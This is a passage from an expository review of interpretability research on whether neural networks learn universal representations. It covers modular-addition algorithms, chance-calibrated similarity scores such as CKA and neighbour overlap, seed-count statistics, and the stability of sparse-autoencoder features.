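3. Add up their support for each candidate. The right answer belongs to all of these approximate cosets, while a wrong one usually misses some.

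McCracken and colleagues tested whether trained networks fit this description by replacing their neurons with fitted waves. Ordinary networks with one to four layers kept 100% accuracy across a wide range of settings. Transformers did too, although their later layers also required waves in *a* + *b*. Neurons in narrow networks often contained a weaker wave with another frequency, but this became less common as width increased.

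Simple neurons may also account for the lines and complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues found in some transformers instead of circles. A wave with only one phase places the numbers along a line, and plotting waves of different frequencies against each other traces a more complicated curve. A network with one of these shapes may therefore still be using waves.

### How many frequencies are enough

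Suppose a network has *m* random frequencies and scores each candidate *c* by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over all of them. The right answer scores *m*. A wrong answer can come close only if it happens to lie near a peak for almost every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least *q*, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

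Here δ is the required lead as a fraction of the top score. For *n* = 59, a lead of 0.1 and a probability of 0.9, the formula gives

m > (8.16 + 3.22) / (3.45 − 1) ≈ 4.65

so five frequencies are enough. For *n* = 5,900, it gives (17.37 + 3.22)/2.45, or about 8.41, so nine are enough. Making the task a hundred times larger adds only four frequencies.

The reason is easier to see if we rearrange the condition as

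(n/2) × (eδ/π)^(m/2) < 1 − q

Candidates equally far above and below the right answer always tie, so the number of different ways to be wrong is about *n*/2, which grows linearly with *n*. The protection against these errors grows exponentially with *m*, since each additional frequency multiplies the left side by about 0.29 when δ = 0.1.

The formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies, which can be more than a network needs. For *n* = 113 it gives six, but Chughtai and colleagues' transformers used only three or four. Networks can also learn more frequencies than the formula gives. Those with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learn every available frequency, which is 29 for *n* = 59. Adding either a trained embedding or more layers reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

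How the number of frequencies grows with *n* is therefore a better test than the number itself. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock-type and Pizza-type transformers and ordinary networks on values of *n* that spanned several orders of magnitude, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. A logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well in each architecture.

A more recent result is hard to reconcile with this. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that networks trained on addition modulo 97 arranged both their embeddings and their output weights in a single circle, which means they used one frequency, whereas the formula gives six. With one frequency, the right answer's score exceeds the next highest by only 0.2% of the top score. McCracken and colleagues accept that such solutions exist, but found them rarely and only at the edge of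 the range of settings they tried.

Tan and colleagues attribute the circle to weight decay, which penalizes a network for using many dimensions. They calculate that when weight decay is strong enough, a circle is better than spreading the 97 answers as far apart as possible in 96 dimensions. Solutions with several circles lie between these extremes, so this comparison doesn't explain why a network would learn one circle and not five. But if weight decay influences how many frequencies survive, the task alone doesn't determine the number.

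### The disc and the torus

The Clock and Pizza algorithms are the hardest case for the single-algorithm view because they seem to differ in their steps, not just their features. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the networks with these labels do much the same thing. They analyze all the neurons in a layer that share a frequency as a group, rather than one by one.

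Their argument depends on the phases of simple neurons. If a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The inputs *a* and *b* appear only in the two sums in brackets, so the combined inputs of such neurons can vary in only two dimensions, however many neurons there are. The two sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza algorithm's midpoint. The points for all possible pairs of inputs fill a disc.

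If the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron, the terms don't combine in this way. The neurons then depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which give the position of *a* on one circle and of *b* on another. All such pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two positions turns the torus into the disc. Neither case produces the circle of the Clock algorithm, whose coordinates are cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

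Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures on addition modulo 59. Two were the transformers with constant and ordinary attention that Zhong and colleagues had associated with Pizzas and Clocks, respectively. The other two had no attention. One added the embeddings of *a* and *b*, and the other concatenated them into one longer list. For each neuron, they found the input pair that activated it most. If a neuron's phases are equal, this pair should have *a* = *b*.

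The strongest pairs lay mostly on or near the line *a* = *b* in both transformers and in the networks that added the embeddings, but were spread widely in the networks that concatenated them. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two transformers differed from each other by about 0.03, and each differed from the concatenating networks by 0.17 to 0.20. The original Clock and Pizza examples, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection, both formed discs, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance in each. In a network with concatenated inputs, four dimensions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as expected of a torus.

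The number of runs is large but not entirely clear. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but the appendices describe 703 of each, which would make 2,812. A separate check used 100 seeds for each architecture at each of three depths and identified shapes by their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed cavity. The first layer was mostly a torus in networks with concatenated inputs and mostly a disc in the others. Later layers tended towards a circle in all four architectures.

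These results make it unlikely that ordinary attention produces a completely separate Clock mechanism, but they don't show that the two transformers are identical. Even the small difference of 0.03 is statistically significant. One of Zhong and colleagues' own measures, which compares how sensitive a logit is to the two embeddings, still gives a difference of 0.78 between the transformers, although some individual networks overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum *a* + *b*, as the Clock algorithm requires. They think attention acts as a weak nonlinear step there.

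The choice between disc and torus depends mainly on the architecture. A network that adds the embeddings before its first layer must have equal phases, because *a* and *b* pass through the same weights. Someone who trained hundreds of seeds of that architecture would find a disc every time, and might conclude that addition requires one.

### What the abstraction excludes

Any group of solutions will have something in common if we describe them loosely enough. For example, all of these networks output the sum of two numbers, which we know without looking inside them. An algorithm broad enough to cover every seed may not rule out any solution.

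The claim that one abstract algorithm underlies the solutions may be too broad to test. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on the number of steps, so even the whole group qualifies. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons respond to approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in the proof that every wave would satisfy the theorem. They also broadened the definition after the exact version failed to describe their networks. And because the algorithm chooses frequencies at random, no set of frequencies that a network might learn could be evidence against it.

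In the appendix to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation. They place their algorithm at the level of the problem. If it belongs there, networks that solve the problem are bound to agree, so their agreement is not a discovery. The claim is interesting only if it is about the level of the algorithm.

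Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues risk something similar when they suggest that networks might universally learn either a torus or a linear projection of one. One such projection drops *b* and leaves a circle that records only *a*, and a network with only that circle couldn't add.

The best reply relies on the account's claim that a network's neurons are waves, rather than on the word "coset". If the neurons are waves, it follows almost automatically that they respond to approximate cosets. But the network could have memorized the answers to all 3,481 pairs separately, without using waves. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) examines this contrast with a lookup table and a shared rule that make identical predictions. Changing one entry in the table need not affect any other, whereas changing the rule affects every pair together. For addition modulo *n*, the table allows n²(n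 − 1) independent changes to the predictions and the rule allows only n − 1, which for *n* = 59 is 201,898 compared with 58.

This count can't identify a network's mechanism by itself. Lžičař measured the same trained network in two ways. When he allowed any change to the weights, the result matched the table, and when he allowed only changes consistent with the rule, it matched the rule. Untrained networks gave the same numbers. Testing a proposed mechanism requires specifying which changes it allows and comparing their effects with those of an independent intervention.

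The abstract account of modular addition does make claims that could have turned out false:

| Claim | What would count against it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer neurons are close to waves with one frequency | Accuracy falls when fitted waves replace them | Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of settings |
| The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of *n* | A fixed number, or a number proportional to *n* | Logarithmic growth in three architectures, but every frequency in one-layer networks without a trained embedding, and one frequency in Tan and colleagues' networks |
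| Networks prefer exact cosets where these exist | All frequencies are equally common | A preference for exact cosets at *n* = 66 |
| The first layer forms a disc or a torus | The circle of the Clock algorithm | Mostly discs and tori, with a few neurons that respond to *a* + *b* |

The exceptions in the second row are partly reassuring, because they show that the account can fail, but they also mean that it isn't universal. The last row is the strongest evidence for the account, because a network that Zhong and colleagues had already labelled a Clock was the obvious place to find a counterexample.

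When *n* is prime, the frequencies are interchangeable, so an abstract algorithm can leave the choice of frequencies to chance without losing information about the task. Clocks and Pizzas aren't interchangeable in this sense, because the Pizza algorithm's logits depend on *a* − *b* however the numbers are renamed. To treat the two as one algorithm, we need evidence like the shared disc.

Even if the account of modular addition is right, the task may not be why the networks share a solution. All of them learned to add, so comparing them cannot show whether the task is responsible. One could train the same architectures on the same pairs with randomly chosen answers, which a network can only memorize. If the neurons in these memorizing networks also had wave-shaped activations, addition could not explain the waves.

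McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets. Their evidence comes from cyclic groups, which have very little internal structure, and from Stander and colleagues' results on permutation groups, which have a great deal. They leave the groups in between to later work. But in tests on S₅, Wu and colleagues could not guarantee any network's accuracy from cosets alone. To prove a guarantee, they also had to specify which representation each neuron belonged to and how the neurons fitted together. An abstraction that covers all groups may have to leave out those details.

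## How much agreement chance produces, and how many seeds a claim needs

If two networks score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, they might share a good deal of structure, or the score might mean nothing. On one widely used scale, two unrelated 1,024-by-1,024 tables of random numbers also score about 0.5. To interpret a score, we need a reference level, which is the score we would expect if a particular cause of agreement were absent.

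### Four reference levels

| Reference level | Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | The same two networks, with the inputs of one in random order | Do the networks respond to the inputs in related ways at all? |
| Untrained networks | Networks with random weights, given the same inputs | Did training produce the agreement? |
| Other seeds | Networks from the same setup with different seeds | Is a difference between networks larger than a new seed alone would produce? |
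| Changed task | Networks trained on a different task, with everything else the same | Does the agreement depend on the task? |

In an invented example, two image classifiers with different architectures have an agreement score of 0.40. With shuffled inputs they score 0.05, so they respond to the photographs in related ways. But untrained versions of them score 0.30, so most of the agreement doesn't require training. Two networks with the same architecture but different seeds score 0.45, so changing the architecture as well makes little difference. Replacing one classifier with a network trained on another task gives 0.38, so hardly any of the agreement is specific to the task. A paper that reported only the 0.40 and the 0.05 would seem to have strong evidence for universality.

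Any two networks that give similar activations to similar photographs will beat the shuffled level, and even networks with random weights often give such activations. Beating it shows only that the two networks respond to the same inputs.

### Why chance agreement is above zero

The scale in the first example is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one makes a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how well the two tables match, and reordering or rotating the units doesn't affect it. Let X be the activations of one network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let Y be the same for the other network. Then

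CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction compares every unit in one network with every unit in the other.

Two unrelated units will still have some covariance in a finite sample. If each has a variance of 1 and there are n inputs, their squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). Two networks with dₓ and d_y units in the layers compared have dₓd_y pairs of units, so the expected total is

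dₓd_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 units in each network and 1,024 inputs, each pair contributes only about 0.001, but the total is about 1,025. The denominator also grows with width, but not enough to cancel the effect. For two unrelated sets of normally distributed random numbers, both with width d and n inputs, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.11 for 128 units, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192.

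Larger models usually have wider layers, so their CKA scores can rise even if they have nothing more in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that width also inflates the score when two networks really are similar. In their example, the true CKA can be 0.25, but the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider for a fixed number of inputs.

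For neighbour overlap, the score that Huh and colleagues used to compare vision models with language models, the level expected by chance does not depend on the networks' width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. Huh and colleagues found an overlap of 0.16 between vision and language models, which looks low on a scale from 0 to 1 but is about 16 times the chance level.

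Searching for the best match raises chance scores further. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If chance scores were independent and followed a normal distribution, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which makes this gap smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with or without such correlations, the gap grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Still, deeper networks tend to be wider too, so they have both more pairs to compare and a higher chance score for each pair.

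### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' remedy works for any similarity score with a known maximum. For a maximum of 1, the steps are:

1. Compute the score with the inputs matched correctly.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one photograph line up with the other network's activations for a different photograph. Compute the score again, and repeat this a few hundred times.
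3. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, call it zero.

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10 and 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, while a perfect score remains 1 in both cases.

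If the real score is the highest among many pairs of layers, the shuffled scores must come from the same kind of search. Each shuffled score is found by applying the same random order to every layer of the second network, comparing all the pairs of layers again, and keeping the highest score. Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best still inflates the result.

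With this procedure, two unrelated networks will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. This guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 photographs with captions. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that more capable models will be more alike, so the researchers calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability:

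| Similarity score | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still exceeded the shuffled level on both kinds of score. The models therefore resemble one another globally, but most of the evidence that this resemblance grows with ability disappeared. The evidence that neighbour overlap grows with ability hardly changed. More capable models agreed more on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

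Two papers from the autumn of 2026 dispute this conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper builds a global score that ignores exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees share.

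After the same calibration, all 204 pairs scored above chance on this measure too, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You et al. then gave less credit to a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two networks. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference reduced the credit to about 39%. Neighbour overlap there kept 39.2% of its original value and tree overlap kept 34.9%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%. The rise with model size also weakened as the rule became stricter. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

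The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap mostly repeats the evidence from neighbour overlap. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links still agreed more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but it is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size.

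Shi and colleagues also question whether the growth in global similarity disappeared. Suppose two networks have a CKA of 0.60 in one pair of layers, where the chance level is 0.15, and 0.45 in another, where it is 0.40. The highest score comes from the first pair, but the highest shuffled score will usually come from the second. Calibrating the maximum therefore gives about (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.33, while calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.53. If the highest chance level rises faster than the real score as models grow, calibration can turn an upward trend into a downward one.

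This happened in some families of language models but not others. The numbers below are the average correlations between the size of the language model and the best CKA score:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. This is a good reason not to treat global convergence as refuted, but it isn't strong evidence for it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

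Their results also raise a doubt about neighbour overlap. For BLOOMZ models at middle depth, changing the normalization of the activations reversed the trend with model size for both scores, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Calibrating the scores against shuffled inputs does not prevent such reversals.

The papers also seem to disagree about the version of CKA that corrects for chance. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration removed its trend, whereas Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by no more than 0.06 in any family. The second result is easier to understand, because this version's chance scores average zero and typically vary by only about 0.001 with 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all families together, while Shi and colleagues measured it within each family, which might explain some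 of the difference.

### Untrained networks as a control

Even if two networks clearly beat the shuffled level, they may not have learned anything in common. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show how easily structure that comes from the inputs can pass for learned features. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model:

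- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the learned embeddings of the tokens left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that even the same word looked different every time.

A language model then wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. The model used this description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. Researchers often treat high scores on this test as evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

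In the largest model, features from the randomized versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. Only the version with noisy embeddings scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that the test distinguishes trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

A random transformer can do well because it still treats the same word similarly each time. An SAE can therefore find a direction that is active for the word "river", say, and a description of that feature is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the randomized models mostly responded to one token or a few.

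Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models. They didn't compare features between seeds, but their result matters for such comparisons. If two random transformers with different seeds each have a feature for "river", a researcher could match the two and count the feature as universal, even though neither network has learned anything. To attribute matches to training, the researcher would have to show that features match more often between trained networks than between untrained ones.

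Untrained networks with rescaled random weights resembled the trained models more closely than the models at their first training step did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who used only the original starting weights as a control might therefore overestimate the effect of training.

The same problem affects scores such as CKA. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that similar inputs tend to have similar activations even in random networks, so two random networks can score highly despite behaving quite differently. It corrects for this by adjusting each network's table of similarities for the similarity of the inputs. After this adjustment, two random image networks scored as much less alike than a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

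Shuffled inputs can't replace untrained networks as a control when the inputs have structure of their own. Photographs of beaches, for example, resemble one another far more than they resemble photographs of cats, and Chen and Bonner's untrained networks shared dimensions when they received photographs. Gröger and colleagues gave the same inputs to two unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of zero, but their inputs were random noise. Probably no two of those inputs were much more alike than any others, so the networks had little structure to preserve.

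### Other seeds as a yardstick

In a test of neighbour overlap, Shi and colleagues included four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in seed. They kept the number of neighbours at ten and increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of each input lie closer to it, so the overlap measures agreement on finer distinctions.

For vision models paired with language models, the median overlap fell by more than 90% on the larger set, from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance would give 0.039 and 0.0006, so the overlap went from about 2 times chance to about 14 times chance. Judged against shuffled inputs, the agreement looks stronger on the larger set. Overlap between the paired Pythia networks, which have different seeds, fell by only about 4%, going by their median trend, while overlap between different vision models fell by more than half. The Pythia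 networks continued to agree on fine distinctions where vision and language models did not, but four pairs from one model family are too few to say how general this is.

### How many seeds a claim needs

The sample size for a claim about a training setup is the number of runs. Using more photographs makes a comparison of two particular networks more precise, but it doesn't show what the next seed will produce.

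Suppose a feature appears in all N runs, and let f be the true proportion of runs in which it would be missing. The chance of seeing it N times in a row is (1 − f)ᴺ. The largest f for which this chance is at least 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Runs, all with the feature | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
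| 29 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Li and colleagues trained four networks. A unit with a perfect match in all four may well be universal, but four runs can't distinguish it from one that is missing from half of all such networks. PolyPythias has ten runs at each size, so a feature that appears in all ten could still be missing from up to 26% of such runs. If it appears in only nine, that upper bound rises to 39%.

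The formula assumes that the researcher chose the feature before looking at the runs. More often, someone finds a feature in one network and then checks whether other networks have it. The first network was certain to have it and doesn't count, so a feature found in one run and confirmed in three others has a bound of 63%, not 53%. Searching through many features is worse. If a network could learn any of 1,000 features and each appears independently in half of all runs, about 63 of them will appear in all four runs by chance. Reporting the best of many pairs of layers creates the same problem. In both cases, the researcher can choose candidates using some of the runs and test them on new ones.

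Comparing runs in pairs can overstate the sample size. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and if all 45 agree, the formula with N = 45 gives an upper bound of 6% on the rate of disagreement. But each run appears in nine of the pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Ten runs provide only five pairs with no run in common, and the bound for five is 45%. In their training experiments, Shi and colleagues counted only pairs with no run in common, and called agreement reliable if they could be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs would agree. Meeting this standard takes at least 29 pairs, or 58 runs, even if every pair agrees.

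Showing that the task makes a difference takes far fewer runs. If the task had no effect, Fisher's exact test gives only about a 3% chance that a feature would appear in all four runs on one task and in none of four on the other. Four seeds per task can therefore be enough to show that the task affects how often a feature appears, but they are far too few to show that the task determines whether it appears. Showing with 95% confidence for each task that the feature appears in at least 95% of runs on the first and at most 5% on the second would take 59 runs on each, with no exceptions.

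## Different features, or different coordinates for the same features

Counting the runs that have a feature requires a matching rule, which defines when features in two networks count as the same. The studies below report that anywhere from 8% to at least 99% of the features in one dictionary have a match in another. The results vary this much partly because the studies use different matching rules and retrain different things.

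### Matching rules

Suppose network A represents two properties of a picture, red in unit 1 and round in unit 2. In terms of those two units, the direction for red is (1, 0) and for round is (0, 1), so a tomato gives (1, 1). Networks B, C and D come from separate training runs. The last four columns show how each compares with A, with a different rule for each column.

| Network | Features | Same directions | Same subspace | Same after rotation | Active on the same pictures |
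|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Red at (0.71, 0.71), round at (−0.71, 0.71) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Large at (1, 0), shiny at (0, 1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | Red in unit 3, round in unit 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.8, nothing matches, because every direction in B is at least 45° from every direction in A and so no cosine exceeds 0.71. The subspace rule requires only that the two pairs of directions span the same plane, which they do. Under the rotation rule, researchers may rotate all of B's activations together before comparing them with A's, picture by picture. The tomato gives (0, 1.41) in B, and rotating this clockwise by 45° gives (1, 1), as in A. The same rotation works for every other picture. Under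 the last rule, two features match if they respond to the same pictures, regardless of coordinates. Li and colleagues compared single units in much the same way.

B has the same features as A in different coordinates, and only the first rule misses this. C has nothing in common with A, yet it passes the first rule perfectly, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Comparing directions therefore makes sense only when both sets of features share a coordinate system. (D shows that the rules don't form a single scale from strict to loose. The subspace rule ignores how the features lie within the plane, while the rotation rule ignores where the plane is.)

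This makes it important to distinguish retraining the SAE from retraining the model. If researchers train several SAEs on the same model, the coordinates stay fixed, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs. Retraining the model may change the coordinates, and if each model gets its own SAE, the SAEs add further disagreement.

### Retraining the SAE

Each SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines how active the feature is on a given input, and the SAE adds the decoder direction to its reconstruction when the feature is active.

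Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the initial weights differed. They then paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

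A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46°, which is a strict requirement in a space with hundreds of dimensions because almost all directions there are nearly at right angles. Pythia-160M's layers have 768 dimensions, where the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.15, so chance can't explain the matches. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one partner gave almost the same share of matches.

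Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine of about 0.1, responded to characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs produced matches for such features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs.

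### Features that recur nearly always or almost never

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a feature in one has a match in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses 96 SAEs to estimate how often each feature would recur. Each SAE learned 16,384 features from the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. Two features match if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7. A feature with matches in 38 of the other 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.4.

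The average probability was about 0.75. Of the features, 52.2% recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, which the paper calls stable, and 9.8% recurred in at most 5%, which it calls unstable. The remaining 38% fell in between. The average is well above the 42% for Pythia-160M, but the dictionaries were half the size, the models differed, and this rule ignores the encoder.

The type of SAE also matters. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, and older ReLU SAEs penalize total feature activation. Explained variance, in the third column, measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

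| SAE type | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Every row describes the same layer of the same GPT-2, so the differences can only come from the SAEs. The 52% figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-2's features that are real. Increasing training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share in the main setting at first, but it then levelled off at about 8%.

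### How much the unstable features matter

The same paper tests whether unstable features matter by removing features from an SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. By these averages, the unstable features removed had about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable ones. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction much more. It also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more when the damaged reconstruction replaced the real activations.

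Stable and unstable features also differ in content. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11.3% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the descriptions for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Unstable features tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings.

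Geneticists would expect something like this, since DNA varies more within a species at positions where changes have little effect on fitness. The analogy applies to the SAE, not to GPT-2, because only the SAE's training seed varied. That training rewards good reconstruction, so a feature that contributes little to reconstruction can differ from run to run.

Unstable features also have some use. In another experiment, the researchers pooled features from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, while one initialized with the least recurrent features did much worse. But during this training, some of the recurrent features drifted towards less recurrent directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

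### Unstable features in a stable subspace

An unstable feature may fail to recur in other SAEs because they missed the part of the activations it represents, or because they captured that part but divided it along different axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues for the second explanation, at least for many features.

As evidence, the paper reports that the unstable features of one SAE effectively span 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as that second SAE's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their direction in one SAE also worked about as well on another. The unstable features of different SAEs therefore tend to lie in the same region.

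These subspaces are large enough, though, that a good deal of overlap would occur by chance. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction. The close agreement between an SAE's own subspace and one from another seed is better evidence than the overlap itself.

A simulation shows how this kind of instability can arise. It used 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 features nearly every time, but those in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs recovered much of the plane itself.

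This resembles the comparison of A and B, where the directions didn't match but the plane was the same. The simulation had 20 true features in that plane, and the SAEs failed to find them. So if real SAEs agree on a subspace but not on the features in it, the model may still have definite features there that this method can't identify.

### Why matches fall as dictionaries grow

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* retrains SAEs on an embedding model from Google, which turns a whole text into one list of 3,072 numbers. Its results for two SAE seeds are:

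| Dictionary size | Features active at once | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Paulo and Belrose saw a similar fall and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. The share of matched features falls, but their number rises from 470 to 17,856, and the larger SAEs agree on far more features than the smaller ones contain. The largest SAEs also have twice as many features active at once, which both of the studies described above found reduces matching, so size alone doesn't explain the fall.

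The paper's explanation is that the model has a fixed list of true features, called atoms, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, features in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. About 73% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, and more common features were more likely to persist. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, no other list of the same size can describe every input exactly with as few features at a time, and any shorter list must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

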